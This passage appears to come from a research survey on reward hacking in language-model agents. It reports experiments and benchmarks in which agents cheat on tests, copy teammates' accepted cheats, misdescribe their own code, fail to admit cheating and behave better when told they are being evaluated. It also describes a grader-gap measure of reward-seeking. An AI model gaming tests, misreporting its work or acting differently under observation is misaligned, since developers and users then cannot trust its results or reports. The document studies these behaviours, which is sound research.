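The Qwen3-4B experiments tested what happens when the detector makes mistakes. A correct solution earned 3.5 points, an honest failure 0.5, and a detected cheat also 0.5. If a detector misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns an average of

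0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than an honest failure. Cheating therefore still pays if fewer than 10% of honest attempts succeed.

Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran each safeguard three times, and most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40–60%. A penalty based on a detector with 90% accuracy gave an average rate of 15%, but only one of the three runs learnt to cheat. From a single run, someone could have concluded that the penalty worked perfectly or that it failed badly.

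A less accurate detector sometimes did better. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalising the model when the probe flagged cheating prevented cheating in all three runs. A language-model judge with about 50% accuracy caught most cheats, so penalties based on it also suppressed cheating. However, they wrongly punished so many honest solutions that the model learnt less about programming.

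In runs where cheating became common despite a probe or judge meant to detect it, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few of these runs to establish why accuracy fell. But a detector that forms part of the reward is itself a proxy, so training can exploit its errors too.

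### Cheating that spreads without training

A model's rate of cheating can also change while its weights stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent had a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed (q = 0 in the simple model above). The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

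Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid found that the cause was an extra sentence, given only to teams, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

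In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of exposure, because cheats are more likely to appear on problems that make cheating easy. In a later experiment that controlled what the agents saw, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

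Approval explains only part of this. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still learn from them how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. About a third of the agents worked on a second problem and none of them cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

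The effect was much weaker outside the original conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

No training took place, so this was not over-optimisation as defined here. Çağatan and Zhao's untrained models had also appeared to exploit rewards in gridworlds. But shared work can make a rare exploit common, and if developers later use such attempts for reinforcement learning, the training will have many more cheats to reward.

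Warnings from honest agents helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat, but the choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Cheating rates in current models

The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes a broader comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, it gave these rates for four models released the month before:

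| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

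A low average cheating rate can hide a serious weakness, since a model that cheated every time in just one of 25 scenarios would score only 4%. Rates also depend on the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models with rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that training methods matter more.

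### Better aims or better anticipation of the grader

A model might cheat less because it has learnt to do what its users want, or because it has learnt to recognise when a grader would penalise cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure the second tendency, called reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

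The researchers changed these beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers a certain style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the developer prefers it).

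If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's has a negative gap. The grader's and developer's preferences need to conflict because otherwise a model that adopted the grader's preference might have assumed that everyone shared it.

They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed fairly close to zero. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in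 the early one.

The method also picked out a model known to exploit rewards. A version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Similar training changed Kimi K2.5's gap much less. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward exploitation and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can exploit rewards out of a narrow habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score highly.

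There is some evidence that a recent model cheats less when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

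The post describes its findings as very tentative, and they also have an innocent explanation: the extra line might have suggested that the shortcut was against the rules, so the model would have been following the designer's wishes by avoiding it. However, some of Fable 5.2's attempts that at first looked like false alarms turned out to be real cheats, in which the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan reported the same rate for both models.

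Asking a model about its conduct isn't conclusive either, because in AISI's tests models did not consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A more direct test would be to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether it starts cheating again. Højmark and colleagues have done this with versions of o3 and several open models, but not with the models that now have the lowest cheating rates.
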